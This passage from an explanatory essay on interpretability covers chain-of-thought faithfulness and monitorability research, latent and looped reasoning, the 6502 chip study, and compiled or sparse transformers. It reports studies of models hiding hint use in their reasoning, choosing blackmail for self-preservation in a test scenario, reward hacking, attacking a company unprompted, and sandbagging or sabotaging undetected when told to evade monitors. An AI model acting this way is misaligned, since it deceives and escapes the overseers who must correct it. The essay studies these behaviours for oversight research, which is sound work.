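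The text is also enough to restart the model. A fresh copy given the prompt and the reasoning so far will compute the same cache again, apart from rounding differences. The text therefore resembles the copies of a program that Wolfberg's users saved on a drum and restarted later. A saved state lets the program continue but does not explain how it got there. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer but not a faithful explanation of the computation, even though people can sometimes read them as logical steps.

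### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

One way to test a chain of thought is to influence the answer secretly and see whether the text mentions the influence. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

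Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The table covers the five hints that added text to the prompt.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
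|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option through unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of hints, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models that wrote longer reasoning did not always acknowledge more hints. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the most, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged 56.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote a quarter as much and acknowledged 84.9%.

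These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second judging method, which searched for keywords first, raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since Young used the models over the internet and a busy server can give different answers to the same prompt.

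Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who can also read the reasoning. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% of the reasoning texts and 0% of the answers.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model says yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument can't have determined the answer. Models trained to reason did better than others but still contradicted themselves in this way.

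Researchers can also compare the text with the activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B while the models were still reasoning. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes identified the answer far earlier than a monitor reading the text. Stopping the reasoning once a probe's confidence was high cut up to 80% of the tokens on these questions, with similar accuracy. It cut only 30% on hard science questions, where the models seem to have needed more of the reasoning. Sentences in which a model changed course appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so they usually reflected real doubt.

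In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in decisions about whether to use a software tool. A probe could often predict the decision before the model had written anything. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has already decided, so they also pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. This reversed the decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision with an account that was plausible but wrong, like Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

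### Cutting the reasoning at a sentence

A chain of thought can still affect the answer even if it is a poor explanation. To find out which parts matter, researchers can halt the model at a sentence and let it continue many times. A halted program on the 650 had only one way to continue, but a model that draws its tokens at random has many. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured a sentence's importance as follows:

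1. They cut the reasoning just before the sentence and generated 100 continuations, each with a new sentence in that place.
2. They cut it just after the original sentence and generated another 100.
3. They dropped continuations from the first set if the new sentence meant much the same as the original.
4. They compared the final answers in the two sets using the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p / q). Here p is the share of continuations that reach a given answer without the sentence, and q is the share with it. Identical distributions give 0.

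The numbers in this table are invented. The only two answers are 19 and 20.

| Sentence | Share answering 19 with it | Share answering 19 without it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me check this by converting to decimal" | 80% | 30% | 0.58 |
| "6 × 16 = 96" | 80% | 78% | 0.001 |

For the first sentence, the calculation is 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58. The second sentence may be essential to the solution, but removing it once makes little difference if the model then nearly always does the multiplication elsewhere.

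Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a model with 14 billion weights and ten hard mathematics problems, which it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three. The accuracy of the continuations declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. It went on to calculate 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits, and identified the conflict with its first answer and the mistake that caused it.

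An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. It doesn't show that sentence 13 matters, because at that point the model has chosen a better approach but hasn't done the calculation. Across all the problems, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

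Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average chain of thought in the study had 144 sentences, so testing every one would take 14,400 continuations. Models also tend to bring an idea back later if it is missing from its original place. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling in *Thought Branches* until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the text.

They used this on a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" seem to reveal the motive, but they were the easiest to remove from the reasoning, and their absence barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone who read the text literally would probably have picked the wrong sentences to explain the decision.

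Editing the text by hand was also a poor test. Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted to discourage blackmail had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model generated them at that point.

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study hints that the reasoning never mentions. They took 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied its first few sentences into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30%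 less often with a hint than without. The text therefore carried the hint's influence to the answer, but the influence usually couldn't be traced to a single sentence, the way the fault in the 650 program could be traced to location 0103.

### A useful record that could be lost

Korbak and colleagues argue that an incomplete record can still be valuable. They propose automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written something as plain as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford on a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Wildeford said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together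 what had happened.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to calling intermediate tokens reasoning, because the name encourages people to treat them as a view of the model's thinking. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that the tokens improve performance without needing to mean anything to a reader, and that it is unwise to rely on them for safety monitoring until someone shows that they correspond to the model's internal computation.

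Korbak and colleagues base their answer on the difference between reasoning that a model has to write down and reasoning that it only tends to write down. A model can usually follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so hint tests mainly measure the tendency. A long, carefully planned act of sabotage might be impossible without written steps. The necessary information would then have to be in the text, but a person might not be able to understand it. They expect that people usually will, because models learn to write from human text. They accept that some dangerous acts need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require writing as models do more within a single pass. This may already be happening, since *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites work by Nanda showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra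 can solve complex reasoning problems without a chain of thought.

Training could also make the text less useful. If developers reward only correct final answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they penalize reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out of the text and still behave the same way. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the text, and to consider it when deciding whether to train or release a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A text could pass both checks without being the reasoning the model used.

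Wang and colleagues use a score that compares the monitor's results with the measured effect of a hint. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts without the hint and 80% with it. Then at least a quarter of its correct answers with the hint are due to the hint, because (80 − 60) / 80 = 0.25. If the monitor detects signs of the hint's influence in 15% of those correct answers, the score is 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%.

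OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and rates it as better aligned than Sol overall.

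### Reasoning without words

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the residual stream from the end of one pass back in as the next input, in place of a token. The model can repeat this several times before it writes anything. With six of these steps, GPT-2 Small can run through its 12 layers seven times in a row, or 84 layers in all, and the text contains no record of the computation in between.

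A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times within one pass. One such model, Huginn, has two opening layers, four that it repeats and two closing layers, according to *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025). With 32 repetitions, a pass goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The model still produces a token at the end of every pass and can write a normal chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens.

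*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest computation a model can perform without an intermediate step that people can read. The number of layers a model runs between tokens gives a rough estimate of this depth. Ouro-2.6B repeats 48 layers four times, so it runs 192, while Llama runs 126, though it has about 150 times as many weights.

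Reasoning steps can sometimes be read even when they aren't in words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied small models trained with Coconut and a similar method called CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers skipped all the wordless steps. This casts doubt on an earlier claim that the models use those steps to search many possibilities at once.

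On arithmetic problems the models did need the steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often read them with the logit lens. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for the wordless steps included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer. When the models answered correctly, the researchers found a complete expected solution in 65–93% of cases, depending on the model. Solutions taken from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time.

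That search requires knowing the solution beforehand. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to work out the steps without it. They guessed which calculation had produced each number, then changed a number in the problem to see whether the result changed as expected. For GPT-2 with Coconut, they reconstructed the reasoning behind 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and 67% if it had to pass all three. Coconut's steps were much harder to recover in a larger model. They caution that the model may not use the steps they found. These models had learned from written solutions, so a model that developed wordless reasoning in some other way might be harder to read.

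For looped models, the results depend on training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the logit lens partway through the computation. In Huginn, the top token matched the model's eventual output at 15–25% of positions, whatever the depth. In Ouro, it matched at 1–7% of positions in the middle of a loop, but at 64–71% at the points where training had required a prediction. Huginn's training varied the number of loops, which probably pushed the model to keep its intermediate activations readable throughout.

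Looped transformers became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information reported that Astra used them. Kahn writes that safety experts feared other companies would follow and take the method further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping is to blame. He argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so writes less, whether or not it has loops.

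Wang and colleagues tested the effect of looping by running the same Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. When they told the smaller model to conceal its use of a hint, going from four loops to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score fell less on engineering questions and showed no consistent decline on the other five tasks. Looped models as a group were no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. They could test only small looped models, because few capable ones have public weights.

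## What does inspection recover when the true steps are known, or built in?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recognize 30, 40 and 70 as the steps of the crossword problem because they already had the solution. For most of what a large model does, researchers have no such solution, so they can't easily tell whether a plausible account of the model is correct. They can find out how far to trust a method by trying it on a system they already understand completely.

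### Every transistor of a game console's chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience this way on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the circuits of real chips under a microscope and mapped the connections among 3,510 transistors. The simulator built from this map gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip for ten seconds each as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

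They knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because engineering students learn one. The chip runs a fetch-execute cycle like the 650's. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

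| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The 186 transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use, and a test with other games would probably have picked out different ones. A neuroscientist who found brain cells that mattered for only one behavior might conclude that they were specialized for it, but the same reasoning would make some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors".

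The other methods gave a mixture of true, false and irrelevant results:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types, such as those that hold a value and those that invert a signal | There is only one physical type, and the groups reflect the circuits around it |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five published examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
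| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The effect runs both ways |
| Summarize all the transistors with six signals | Signals that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

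None of this revealed the cycle of fetching and executing, even with complete access to the intermediate values. A programmer on the IBM 650 knew that cycle from the start. A 6502 programmer with a debugger can read the accumulator as a single eight-bit number. Jonas and Kording's recordings also contained those eight bits, but unlabeled and among thousands of other signals.

The experiment leaves open whether someone could have found the labels another way. Jonas and Kording did not control which instructions the chip was executing, and they wrote that disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they had. They also thought that someone who knew processors contain adders could have searched for one. A researcher who made the chip do nothing but add could look for wires that always carried the sum. Activation patching similarly compares two prompts that differ in only one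 respect.

### What the critics said

The results divided neuroscientists. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at a workshop told Jonas they had thought of the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from one moment to the next, have spare circuits that take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. Unlike a chip, which can run any number of programs, they have no separate software.

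Neural networks fall between the two. A trained model's weights stay fixed while it runs, and a researcher can usually repeat a run exactly, as on the chip. But later layers can compensate for a missing part, and the weights contain both the model's knowledge and the way it uses that knowledge. A part that serves only one topic is therefore more plausible in a model than a transistor that serves only Donkey Kong is on a chip.

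Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggested working upwards from the smallest parts. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor to learn what it does, then study a handful together to identify logic gates, then study an adder. With the wiring diagram, this might produce an account an engineer would accept. Benster was unsure about the next level up in the brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether they form a hierarchy. Neural network researchers face a similar doubt when choosing whether to study neurons, features, heads or layers.

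*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the 6502 study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. Recent work on real hardware suggests how useful such knowledge can be. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reverse-engineer circuits they did not design. In a pilot with 148 runs, agents wrote and debugged their own programs to extract circuits from chip layouts. Disguising a circuit without changing its function did not slow them down. These agents have presumably read a great deal about how engineers build chips, and Jonas and Kording deliberately left that knowledge out of their analysis.

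### Compiling a program into a transformer

For transformers, researchers can make a fully understood test case by writing the program first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward block does. A select-aggregate operation chooses some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

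One example finds what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The program has two variables. *is_x* is 1 if the current token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and *frac_prevs* is the average of *is_x* over all tokens up to and including the current one. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations, showing which ones need the results of others.
2. It lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the length of the text are limited.
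3. It translates each operation into a feed-forward block or an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers so that each result is ready before another part needs it.
5. It gives every variable its own place in the residual stream, which nothing else may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has a residual stream of 14 numbers per token. Twelve describe the input, one holds *is_x* and one holds *frac_prevs*. Given the text "x a c x", it works as follows:

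| Stage | Value | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention block | Changes nothing | – | – | – | – |
| First feed-forward block | *is_x* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention block | *frac_prevs* | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second feed-forward block | Changes nothing | – | – | – | – |

At the last token, the attention head gives each of the four letters a share of 1/4, so the result is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1/2. The two idle blocks are there only because every layer must have one block of each type.

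This table is a planning chart, and it makes a planted error as easy to find as it was on the 650. If someone changes the program to look for "a" instead of "x", the output becomes 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The second and third answers are still correct by coincidence, so someone checking only those would miss the fault. Halting the model after the first feed-forward block shows 0 1 0 0 where the chart has 1 0 0 1.

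Unlike real models, Tracr's compiled models keep each variable in its own place and leave out the rescaling that normal transformers use. To make a harder case, Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress a compiled model's residual stream into fewer numbers, keeping the model's other weights fixed. The compressed models dropped features they did not need and stored the less important ones in superposition. Researchers can use such a model to check a method for untangling features, because they know which features went in.

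### Test models with an answer key

Even a compressed Tracr model has weights that training would be unlikely to produce, so a method could work on it and fail on a normal model. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 more realistic test models. Of these, 85 are transformers trained to match the output of a Tracr-compiled model, both in normal runs and under activation patching.

The remaining model implements a simplified version of the circuit that researchers proposed for GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Kristi and Juana. It has six layers with four attention heads each and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

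When a model's true circuit is known, a researcher can check whether a method identifies the right parts. If the circuit has four parts and the method selects five, three of them correct, it has found 75% of the circuit and 60% of its selections are right. The known circuit also specifies which part corresponds to which variable before the test begins. This largely avoids the problem Sutter and colleagues identified, in which a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

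Researchers still use both types of model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses compiled RASP programs and the more realistic versions. A method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on a large one, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will, because each test model does one small job that a short program can describe completely.

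### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can also restrict a model during training so that people can read what it learns. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, which reverse the direction of Tracr. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes the method as training a constrained transformer that can then be converted into a readable program. The model can use only operations that RASP could express. For example, a variable might have to take one of a fixed list of values, and an attention head might have to select a single position instead of blending many.

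Tamkin and colleagues' codebook features, from the same year, restrict the activations. At each layer, the model must build its activation from a few entries in a fixed list of vectors, so a researcher who halts it can read which entries the model used instead of thousands of decimals. Both methods give up some of a normal transformer's flexibility, and both were demonstrated on models far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

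OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers restrict the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many numbers.

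To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of model parts, called a circuit, that could do it with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in normal, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

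One circuit determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. The first feed-forward block computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for either type of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string is about to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second. The full circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and a person can follow it from layer to layer.

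Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The table below uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Flat, correct |
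| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Flat, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Nested, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both types of mistake from the circuit, then showed that the complete model made them. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The successful predictions are better evidence than a tidy diagram, because an account that merely fitted the original examples would not be expected to predict new failures.

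The researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The circuits weren't equally easy to isolate. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task. Some parts did more than one job, and some features carried information in their exact size, so knowing whether they were on or off was not enough.

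The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model.

They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translated activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the number for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a different feature had a weaker effect.

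*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a person can individually interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense models. Even if every weight in Llama had a clear meaning, researchers would still need software to find the few that mattered for one answer.

### Transformers that run ordinary programs

Several projects in 2026 built transformers that carry out conventional programs instruction by instruction. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes an eight-layer transformer whose weights come from formulas rather than training. A compiler translates programs written in a subset of C into instructions of 22 types. The examples include a Snake game of 210 instructions and a Sudoku solver of 284. Each forward pass executes one instruction, and the model's output becomes its next input until the program ends.

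| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the current instruction |
| 2 | Decodes it and reads the numbers it needs |
| 3 | Follows pointers to other memory locations and corrects rounding errors |
| 4 | Subtracts one number from another |
| 5 | Writes the result to memory |
| 6 | Computes the next address and checks whether to branch |
| 7 | Chooses between the next address and the branch address |
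| 8 | Resets stored values to exactly 1 or −1 |

A researcher could single-step Loom much as a programmer stepped through the 650, stopping after each pass to read the memory, or partway through a pass to see the fetched instruction. The default version keeps the whole machine state, including the program, in a table of 155 by 1,024 numbers. The weights serve as the interpreter and are the same for every program.

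Halting only at layer 4 might still mislead someone into thinking that the Snake game does nothing but subtract. All 22 types of instruction use the subtraction in that layer, because layer 2 prepares two numbers whose difference is the result that the instruction requires.

The subtraction also departs from the school method, although a person designed it. For each binary digit, the layer computes *D*, the difference between the two numbers counting only that digit and those to its right. If the digit's place value is *P*, the result has a 1 there when *D* is between −*P* and −1, or at least *P*. Take 010 − 001, which is 2 − 1:

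| | Left digit | Middle digit | Right digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place value *P* | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference *D* | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A person subtracting on paper would start at the right, borrow from the middle column and then move left. Loom works out all the digits at once. Its borrows all appear in the same layer, and only as differences between pairs of neurons. Haiku added 36 and 59 without a visible carry, which need not be a quirk of training. Loom's human designer also avoided working column by column, because a transformer can do arithmetic faster in parallel.

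In Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026), Christos Tzamos and others at the company announced a transformer that can run any C program for millions of steps. As Turkcan describes it, the model has seven layers, receives the program as input tokens, and executes it as a growing trace. This trace resembles those of EDSAC's checking routines more than a chain of thought does, because the model carries out the program by writing the trace.

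Neither system is a general language model, but researchers have also added exact computation to existing language models. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiled circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. To avoid disturbing what the models had learned, Sah extended the residual stream and put the circuits in the new part. On 1,200 six-digit problems, the two models scored 99.17% and 100%. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples instead gave 42.2% and 61.7%.

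In these models, a researcher knows where the arithmetic happens and what each step should produce. The language model around the circuit, including the learned processes that turn a question into words, is no easier to understand than before. Compiling a computation exactly also doesn't make it readable. *LM2* compiles one trained network into the weights of another, and the inner network's learned calculations still need as much explaining as they did on their own.

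*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) starts with an explanation in ordinary language, uses it to write the weights without a compiler, and then tests them. The explanation exists before the model does, just as the 650's planning chart existed before the program ran.

### Models that imitate a debugger

Language models can also learn to predict what a debugger would show. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models on records of Python programs running under a debugger. The user gives the model a program and a debugger command, such as stepping into a function, stepping over it or continuing to a breakpoint. The model predicts which line comes next and what values the variables will have.

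Suppose a program sets `total` to 0 and then adds 4 and 7 to it in a loop. When the user asks for the state after the second addition, the neural debugger should answer that `total` is 11. A normal debugger would run the program and read that value from memory. The neural debugger generates the value as text, so its answer can be wrong even when the program is correct, although the paper reports accurate predictions of intermediate states.

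The displayed variables belong to the Python program, not to the model. If the model answered 12, a researcher who wanted to know why would have to inspect its activations, using the same hooks, probes and patches as for any other language model.
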